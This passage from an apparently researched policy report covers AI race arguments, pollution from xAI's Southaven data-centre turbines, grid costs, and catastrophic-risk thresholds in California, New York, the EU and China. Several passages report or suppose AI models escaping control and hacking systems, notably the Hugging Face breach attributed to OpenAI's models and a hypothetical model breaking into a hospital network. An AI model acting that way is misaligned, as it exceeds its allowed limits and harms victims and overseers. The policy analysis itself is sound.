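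Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks developers should continue, more slowly, unless they learn that nobody can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that. The disagreement is partly about evidence, because someone who starts from Hubinger's 10% could reasonably ask developers to show first that they can build AI safely, which is closer to how regulators treat nuclear reactors.

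### China and the incident hotline

Amodei's plan allows democracies to slow down only by as much as they lead China. He warns that if they slow by more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could get ahead, take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and give China the means to dominate democracies militarily.

This limit makes it hard to gain the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. If American companies are six months ahead, a delay of more than six months would put them behind Chinese companies. To gain more time, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei wants to do both, by keeping export controls in place while seeking an agreement on safety.

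In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more of its factories. A superior model can't produce drones without minerals, energy, engineers and supply chains. Bauschard wants anyone who claims that China is ahead to name the specific capability, show that it would work outside a benchmark, and explain why the other side couldn't counter it.

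He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that the same systems will obey the Chinese government. Amodei can be defended, because he mentions both dangers and obedient AI could be a military threat even if humans never lose control of it. But if losing control is the greater danger, a country that hurries to win the race may just lose control of its AI before other countries do.

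Bauschard's most important objection is that China might move against Taiwan or attack the American AI effort if its leaders thought American companies were about to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Export controls that lengthen the American lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but could also make Beijing more afraid of falling permanently behind. Controls would be less dangerous if the United States combined them with a credible offer for both countries to slow down together.

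The United States and China have taken one modest step towards cooperation. In September, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House announced that it was establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A prompt call could prevent retaliation and help the hospital contain the damage.

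A hotline doesn't slow AI development, and governments can use it to share only what they know. In July, Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI had traced it to its own models. If the same thing happened to a Chinese victim, American officials would have nothing useful to report until the developer had identified its model as the source and told them. The accord would help somewhat by making companies monitor their models better, but the reports it calls for go to the company's board, so officials might still hear about an incident too late.

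## Pollution and power costs around AI data centres

The White House accord covers the dangers of AI models, but the data centres that run the models already affect their neighbours. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a signatory of the accord, has powered two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, partly with gas turbines that had no air permit. Most of those turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

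xAI ran more than 30 turbines at the first data centre, Colossus 1, for over a year before it received a permit in July 2025, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The Shelby County permit covers 15 turbines and requires strict pollution controls. That month, an xAI subsidiary bought land in Southaven, about a mile from the second data centre, Colossus 2.

### The exemption for turbines on trailers

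Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national air quality standards and each state writes a plan for meeting them. In Mississippi, the Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) reviews air permit applications and a Permit Board votes on them. A company needs a permit before it starts building. If its plant could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, the company must also install the best available pollution controls and use computer models to show that the plant won't cause the region's air pollution to exceed the standards.

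xAI told MDEQ about its plans on 25 July 2025. Four days later MDEQ replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt. It called them "mobile" because they would stay on trailers, and "temporary" because each would leave within 12 months. The letter is among the exhibits to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI on behalf of members who live nearby, so its brief argues one side, but it takes its turbine counts from the company's reports to the state and from aerial photographs.

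MDEQ's exemption set no limit on the number of turbines, and xAI kept adding them. There were 46 by 2 May, according to Our Tupelo's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits*, and 57 by mid-June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

| Date | Turbines in Southaven without an air permit |
|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 |
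| December 2025 | 27 |
| Mid-April 2026 | 33 |
| Early May 2026 | 46 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 69 |

MDEQ said in May that xAI did not have to tell the agency about new turbines. When reporters asked whether there was any limit, MDEQ said it was "evaluating the situation" (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*).

The 12 months run separately for each turbine, so a company that keeps bringing in new ones can operate an unpermitted power plant for much longer than a year. In Southaven this will have lasted almost two years, because the newest turbines may run until 14 July 2027. MDEQ also relaxed the 12-month limit itself. In an order of 30 July 2026, it let 13 turbines run longer, three of them by up to five months, because supply problems had delayed the permanent turbines that will replace them. The NAACP's lawyers complained that MDEQ and the company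 had negotiated the order in secret, according to the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental groups call out SpacexAI and MDEQ over Agreed Order*. (xAI is now part of SpaceX.)

The EPA has been inconsistent. In January 2026 it wrote in a new rule that a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary, which undercuts the exemption. But it did not make xAI apply for a permit, and in July its administrator, Lee Zeldin, backed an attempt to end the NAACP's lawsuit (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*). In *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out the tension between the rule and the government's position in court.

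Residents had no hearing before the temporary turbines arrived, but they did get one on the 41 permanent turbines, for which xAI sought a permit. More than 200 came in February 2026, and according to the NAACP (2026), nobody spoke in favour. Stribling's *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven* reports that the Permit Board approved the turbines unanimously in March. The NAACP had protested that the board was meeting on an election day, with three business days' notice.

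### What the permit would have changed

The NAACP calculates that the 27 turbines on site in December 2025 could emit about 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is about seven times the 250-ton threshold and more than twice what the next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area reported. Earthjustice, one of the two groups representing the NAACP, says in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) that the full fleet could emit more than 5,000 tons.

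These figures are for potential emissions, so the turbines probably emitted less. But the law's 250-ton threshold also applies to potential emissions, and a permit would have required xAI to monitor its actual emissions.

xAI's plans for its permanent plant show how much pollution controls matter. The company says the plant will generate 1.2 gigawatts, and its modelling estimates that the plant will emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 0.35 tons per megawatt. For the 27 temporary turbines, which had a capacity of at least 495 megawatts, the figure was up to 3.5 tons per megawatt, about ten times as much. The difference fits the EPA's finding that the usual control system for gas turbines, which turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water, is often designed to remove more than 90% of them.

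The NAACP's engineer found pollution controls on the 14 smallest of the 33 temporary turbines present in April, and xAI said in July that it was investing in more controls. The permanent plant could release over 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants of all kinds and more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases each year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

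The exemption saved xAI time. The permit for the permanent turbines took less than seven months from application to approval. If xAI had applied for a permit for the temporary turbines and waited as long, Colossus 2 would have lost several months of power from Southaven, and its neighbours would have breathed much less pollution afterwards. Several months can seem very valuable to a company in a race, but the neighbours got nothing in return for the extra pollution.

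### Conflicting evidence on the air

The plant is half a mile from the nearest homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. Stephanie Norvell, one of the NAACP's witnesses, lives less than a mile away. She and her husband are both cancer survivors with heart conditions, and she worries about gardening or sitting on her deck. Neighbours also complain of a constant hum.

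Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form ozone and fine particles. Fine particles raise the risk of heart disease, lung disease and early death, and a federal court found in an earlier case that no level of them is known to be harmless. A new plant can therefore make some residents ill even if the region meets every air standard.

xAI says its monitoring shows that air quality "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards". That is hard to judge without knowing where the monitors stood, what they measured and which way the wind was blowing. The American Lung Association gave both counties around the plant an F for ozone in 2026, but that grade covers pollution from every source, including traffic, and says little about the turbines' share.

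Measurements around Colossus 1 in Memphis also appear to conflict. A consultant hired by the city tested the air at three places over two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants it tested for, which did not include ozone. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, used satellite data and reported that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen 79% compared with before xAI arrived. Both results could be right, because two days of sampling can easily miss a peak, and a higher peak need not mean that the average rose much. Satellites also measure the gas through a column of air, not just at the height where people breathe.

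The most useful evidence for Southaven is xAI's modelling for the permanent plant, which predicted that pollution as far as 20 kilometres away would exceed "significant impact levels". Regulators use those levels in permit reviews to decide which effects need closer study, so exceeding one doesn't show that anyone will fall ill. But the temporary fleet could emit several times as much nitrogen oxide as the modelled plant, and xAI started running it without the review that a permit requires.

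None of this evidence measures illness. If asthma attacks become more common in Southaven, doctors will not be able to tell which ones the turbines caused, much as in Hansson's example of the chemical and leukaemia. That makes compensation difficult and is a good reason to control the pollution beforehand.

### The race argument in court

The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026 under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the law. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Its motion, *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), cites a January 2025 executive order that makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and another from the same week that calls for more energy infrastructure.

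The department attached a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who called the continued operation of xAI's Grok model "a matter of paramount national security". He wrote that Grok, working through the Maven targeting system, had helped American forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran campaign. He warned that a shortage of power or computing capacity could severely affect tools the Pentagon relies on.

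This version of the race argument is more concrete than "staying ahead in AI" because Stanley names a system and what the military does with it. But Grok can be useful without needing these turbines to run without permits. The government would also have to show that the Pentagon's share of xAI's computing could not run on other power, or on turbines with proper controls. xAI had already obtained a permit for turbines of the same model in Memphis.

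The Justice Department argued that enforcing the Clean Air Act is up to the executive branch, so the court could not review its reasons for wanting the case dismissed. The department did not ask the judge to weigh the Pentagon's needs against the neighbours' health. If its argument had succeeded, the government could have ended any such lawsuit by declaring it contrary to federal policy.

On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected the Trump administration's request to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI, though she let the government join the case. She wrote that Congress wanted private citizens to have the right to sue even if federal and state officials choose not to enforce the Act themselves (quoted in Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*).

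On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). xAI had argued that it relied on MDEQ's letter. Brown accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" the company of its view but held that this view did not bind the court. Her ruling removes xAI's main defence but doesn't decide whether the company is liable. MDEQ still maintained in October that the turbines complied with state rules.

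The neighbours would receive no money from this suit even if they won on every claim, because penalties under the Act go to the US Treasury. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, so a single violation lasting a year would cost xAI at most about $45 million. That is a small sum for a company planning to spend $20 billion in Southaven, but the total could be many times larger if the court counts each turbine separately. An order to stop the turbines or fit pollution controls would help the neighbours more, though its value falls each month as xAI retires the turbines anyway. Some residents filed their own suit in June.

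### Who gains from the data centres

Mississippi's leaders have celebrated xAI's $20 billion plan for a new data centre in Southaven as a record investment, according to News From The States. Governor Tate Reeves promised hundreds of permanent jobs when he announced it in January 2026. He later urged the Justice Department to intervene in the lawsuit, and the state warned that shutting off the turbines would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption" to its economy.

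The $20 billion investment benefits the area, but the area will not receive the full amount. Much of the cost of an AI data centre goes on chips and other equipment made elsewhere, and Mississippi exempts qualifying data centres from several taxes. Hundreds of jobs are also few for an investment of this size. If the project created 500 jobs, for example, the company would be investing $40 million per job.

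The gains and the pollution also go to different people. The state as a whole benefits from the investment, while people who live within a mile or two of the plant breathe most of its emissions. Some of the pollution drifts into Memphis, whose residents cannot vote for the Mississippi officials who approved the plant.

### How data centres raise other people's bills

xAI takes less power from the public grid by running its own turbines, but they pollute the air nearby. A company that connects to the grid instead spares its neighbours that pollution but may raise electricity bills for people hundreds of miles away.

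In parts of the United States this happens through a capacity market, in which the grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. The operator holds an auction, accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, and pays every plant the price of the last offer it accepted. Suppose a region needs 100 units of capacity and the last one costs $50, so customers pay $5,000 in total. New data centres then raise the need to 105 units, and the last one costs $80, which brings the total to $8,400. If each customer pays for the capacity it needs, the data centres pay $400 and everyone else pays $8,000, which is $3,000 more than before for the same service.

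PJM runs the largest such market, and the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. The market's price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day to about $270 for the year starting in June 2025. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, estimated that existing and expected growth in data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total cost. That $9.3 billion is about $140 for each person in the region, though businesses, including the data centres, pay part of it.

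The estimate compares the auction with an otherwise identical one without the data centres' growth. With fewer new data centres, some power plants might have closed, which would have pushed the price back up. The true figure could therefore be lower, but the data centres' effect would still be large unless the monitor has greatly overestimated it. High prices should eventually attract new power plants, but customers pay those prices long before a new plant can open.

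Memphis buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility outside PJM, so xAI's neighbours don't pay these costs. Nobody asked PJM's customers whether they would pay more so that AI companies could expand quickly. They can complain to their state's utility regulator, but the regulator doesn't set the auction price.

### Faster permits, local votes and company pledges

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and for the gas turbines and power lines that serve them. He told the EPA to help by revising its rules, including those under the Clean Air Act. The order can't approve a plant by itself, because state boards such as Mississippi's still issue most air permits, but it can change how much those boards must require of applicants.

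Local governments have more power over land use than over air pollution. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a proposed one. The same month, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer continued the project outside the city limits, and in December the state's utility regulator approved a deal to supply it with power. A vote like Tucson's can deny a project city services such as water, but it can't stop the developer from building just outside the city.

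AI companies have responded to anger over bills with promises. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. In February Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and to offset the centres' effect on prices. In March several large companies, including xAI, signed a White House pledge to pay for the power their data centres need. Anthropic's promise to offset price effects matters most in markets like PJM, where a company can pay for all the grid infrastructure it uses and still raise the price of capacity for everyone else.

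A regulator can turn part of such a promise into an obligation. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission ruled that new data centres served by AEP Ohio, a large local utility, must pay for up to 12 years for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. This makes other customers less likely to have to pay for power lines built for an AI company that overestimates its needs or goes out of business. The rule doesn't lower the price of capacity in PJM's auction, which Ohio's customers also pay.

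## Thresholds in law in the United States, the European Union and China

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which turned another set of company promises into legal obligations. It requires large developers to have safety frameworks and sets a numerical threshold for the harm they must plan for.

### California's 50 people or $1 billion

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm also has to come about in one of three ways:

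- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Most of the duties apply to developers that have revenue above $500 million a year and train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. With each new model they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries about models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of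 death or serious injury. The law also bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and warn the authorities.

None of these duties forbids a company from taking a catastrophic risk. If a developer's staff believed there was a 5% chance that its new model would help someone kill thousands of people, SB 53 would still let the company release it, as long as the company's own framework allowed this and it described the risk honestly. The law's numerical threshold determines which dangers a company has to plan for and report.

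SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifies how severe the harm must be but not how probable. A "foreseeable and material" risk could have a probability of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Nuclear regulators set both severity and probability, whereas SB 53 requires each developer to define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

A company that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect a fine.

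California had considered stricter rules. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people instead of 50 and would have required audits from 2030. The final law covers smaller disasters but doesn't require audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it.

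### What California's definition leaves out

SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face breach caused neither. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, called this gap a mistake. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach under the much older law of public nuisance. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments, a cost that SB 53 doesn't make developers pay.

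The death toll from the strike on the school in Minab was three times the threshold in California's SB 53, but the law would not cover a similar strike because it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Even if a court found a strike unlawful, an officer's approval would probably count as human oversight. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so it offers little protection to people near a military target.

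One exclusion is better designed because it lets a developer ignore the risk from information only if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer whose model gives out instructions for making a weapon is not excused because a rival's model already does the same. This keeps marginal risk from rising with each release, although someone could weaken the protection by posting a model's instructions on an ordinary website.

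Members of the public can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but does not have to review reports from anyone else, and the state's public records law doesn't cover any of these reports. From January 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary, so people exposed to a risk may learn that an incident happened without learning which company was responsible.

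### New York's lower number and weaker rule

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have gone further by forbidding large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* gives the threshold for critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the deadline for reporting an incident as 72 hours.

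Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that New York and California now use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The amendments therefore halved the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk, but they also removed the ban on unreasonable risks. The ban would probably have protected people exposed to the risk better than the lower threshold does.

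National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) adds that the amendments lowered the penalties and limited the law to developers with revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The main advantage of New York's law is that it creates a specialised regulator. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules for developers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its staff could learn to distinguish careful frameworks from vague ones and require more of developers whose frameworks are vague. Whether they will is not yet known, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

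### Europe lets developers choose a limit and holds them to it

The European Union's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", which covers serious harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society from the most capable general-purpose models, but it sets no casualty figure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must assess and reduce these risks, and can show that they do so by following a voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

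Under the Code, a developer must state what level of each systemic risk it would accept. The Future of Life Institute summarises this duty as setting clear, measurable thresholds, explaining how they guide decisions, and justifying why the approach keeps people safe. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards fail.

Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous if it lets more than 20% of novices complete a key step in making a pathogen. In tests, 14% succeed. If the developer thinks that better prompting could add 8 percentage points, it should treat the result as 22% and conclude that the risk is unacceptable.

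A company that signs the Code promises to go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. SB 53 contains no such rule, though it requires companies to follow their own frameworks. Under the European approach, the developer still chooses the limit, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions.

The Commission's AI Office can challenge that choice. It receives each signatory's framework and a report on each new model, but a company doesn't need its approval to release the model. If it doubts that a company has met its duties, it can demand documents, test the model, and require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion,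 the maximum would be €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's limit for a single violation.

These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to show how strictly the AI Office will judge companies' limits, and the office may have trouble rejecting a limit when the Act gives no figure to compare it with. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison found that OpenAI had not explained how it chose its thresholds, and that Anthropic described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

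Companies that refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, still have to obey the Act. They must justify their precautions in some other way, and they have not promised to follow the Code's rule on when to stop.

Europe also counts much smaller harms as reportable. A single death that a model directly or indirectly causes is a serious incident, and signatories normally have ten days to report it. California counts a single death if it results from a loss of control or the theft of a model, but not if it results from a model's bad medical advice.

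### China's numbers are about content

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee updated in September 2025, covers some of the same dangers as the Western rules, including help with weapons and loss of human control. It suggests grading risks by how people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The framework is guidance, and it doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage would be unacceptable.

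In China, under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

Under a 2024 technical standard for these assessments, an assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. A model could meet all these limits and still help someone plan a cyberattack. Much of what the tests screen out is political speech, so the limits protect the government at least as much as they protect users.

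Chinese researchers have proposed limits for catastrophic risks, and the red lines from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI are the most developed. In Beijing in 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Neither proposal binds any company, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

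American companies that describe China as a rival without rules in the AI race are wrong, because Chinese regulators can block a chatbot before launch, a power California's regulators lack. But China created that power to control content, so it is little evidence that Chinese developers take more care over the disasters that worry people elsewhere.

| Rule | What counts as too much | What follows | Maximum fine |
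|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The developer must plan, publish and report | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same | Similar duties, with a specialised regulator | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | A level the developer sets and justifies | Signatories may not go ahead above that level; regulators can restrict or withdraw the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
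| China, generative AI rules | More than a set share of unacceptable answers | The service can fail its assessment before launch | Depends on which other law the company broke |

### How likely such an event is

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, a threshold close to California's. The median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) put it at 70%. The general public's figure was 35%.

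Experts and superforecasters think that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to happen by 2035. Together, the experts' answers imply a chance of about 31% that it will happen in the next nine years.

The survey and SB 53 use almost the same number of deaths, but the survey's damage figure is 100 times larger. If an AI system carried out a cyberattack on its own and caused $5 billion of damage without killing anyone, the attack would count under SB 53 but not in the survey. However, the survey covers more kinds of events, because it includes any event that AI drives. Forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. A faulty program that shut down a power grid could count in the survey but fall outside SB 53's three routes to catastrophe. The 62% is therefore not an estimate of the probability of an event that meets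 SB 53's threshold, which could be higher or lower.

There is no record of past AI disasters to check these forecasts against, but they suggest that informed people expect the kind of event California's figure describes. That makes the figure sensible for planning but alarming as a limit. Spread evenly, a 62% chance by 2050 is about 4% a year. This is some 40 times the risk of major disaster that British nuclear regulators consider tolerable, though the forecast covers all the AI in the world.

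SB 53 also has no higher threshold for larger disasters. It puts the risk of killing 51 people in the same category as the risk of killing a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, with the same maximum fine for a company that fails to report its assessment. Experts put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5% if AI advances rapidly and 1% if progress is slow.

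Small harms can add up without any of them reaching the $1 billion threshold. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Experts expect losses of $70 billion in 2031 if AI advances rapidly and $46 billion if it advances slowly. The extra $24 billion that year could come from millions of thefts, each far below the threshold.

### Washington's attempt to override the states

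In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were seeking to block state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order also aimed at preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

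In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

The administration's case is partly the race argument that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down, burden start-ups most and endanger the country's lead in AI. This concern is fair for state AI laws in general but weak for the laws on catastrophic risk, because New York copied California's definition and the main duties in both states apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

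A better argument for a national rule is that a catastrophe wouldn't be confined to one state. An engineered epidemic could kill people in Ohio, who couldn't vote for the California legislators who wrote SB 53. The federal government also knows more about weapons and foreign threats than any state. SB 53 seems to reflect part of this reasoning, because it yields to federal law and overrides city and county rules on the same subject.

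Opponents reply that the president is attempting what only Congress can do. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, and EPIC told the Federal Trade Commission much the same about the agency's proposal. They are largely right about the order, which can direct government lawyers to sue but can't cancel a state law. The agency's power is less clear, because valid federal regulations can override state law, but a policy statement is not a regulation.

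Lawsuits may push a state to weaken its AI law even if no court rules against it. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker version before any court had ruled. Colorado had amended the act before, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states had continued to regulate AI.

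The Justice Department has also backed xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and the company appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The case is about freedom of speech, so it is unlikely to settle whether federal policy can override state laws on catastrophic risk.

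### What Congress might put in their place

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also have created federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

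The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Obernolte introduced in July, comes closer than SB 53 to stating how much risk is acceptable. It repeats California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but under the bill, precautions are acceptable only if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

This is the method of adding up harms and benefits that Hansson criticises. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing 50,000 deaths, or 1,000 deaths on average. If officials value each life at $13 million, roughly what American agencies use, the expected harm is $13 billion. With expected benefits of $15 billion, the model would pass even if the people who gained were not the ones in danger, because who gains is not part of the definition.

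The bill is stronger on who checks the companies. The Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers, and could revoke the licence of any organisation that lost its independence from the AI industry. That would partly address Karpf's worry about captured evaluators. The bill would also count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify.

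Other proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model. A bipartisan bill introduced after the Hugging Face breach would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Senate negotiators reportedly want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Giving up state laws for that federal power could benefit the public, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act can't stop a release. But the benefit would depend on one government using the power against companies it wants to win the race.

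The US government can already restrict some models without a new law. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it used export controls on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls limit who may receive a technology, and officials can use them without stating how much harm they would accept.

By December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills, and the state laws on catastrophic risk stood. The House will have a Democratic majority from January. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, so that a state could keep any law that protects people better.

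A federal floor would answer much of the opposition, but someone would have to decide which law protects people better. If a state gave developers three days to report an incident, and federal law gave them longer but imposed a larger fine, each side could claim that its law was stricter. Congress could avoid some of those disputes by requiring that each provision be compared separately. The state could then keep its three-day deadline and apply the federal fine.

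## Which institutions could set limits legitimately

California's law lets developers decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, while Europe's lets officials challenge the developers' decision. Neither law settles who has the right to decide. Political philosophers have studied that question for states and international organisations, and five tests drawn from their work apply equally well to a company or a regulator.

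### Where the five tests come from

One old idea is that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to the Roman law of Justinian: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." They illustrate the principle with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Even if Americans supported the project, people in the countries it harmed would have no democratic way to object. A developer whose model might help someone start an epidemic is in much the same position as the billionaire.

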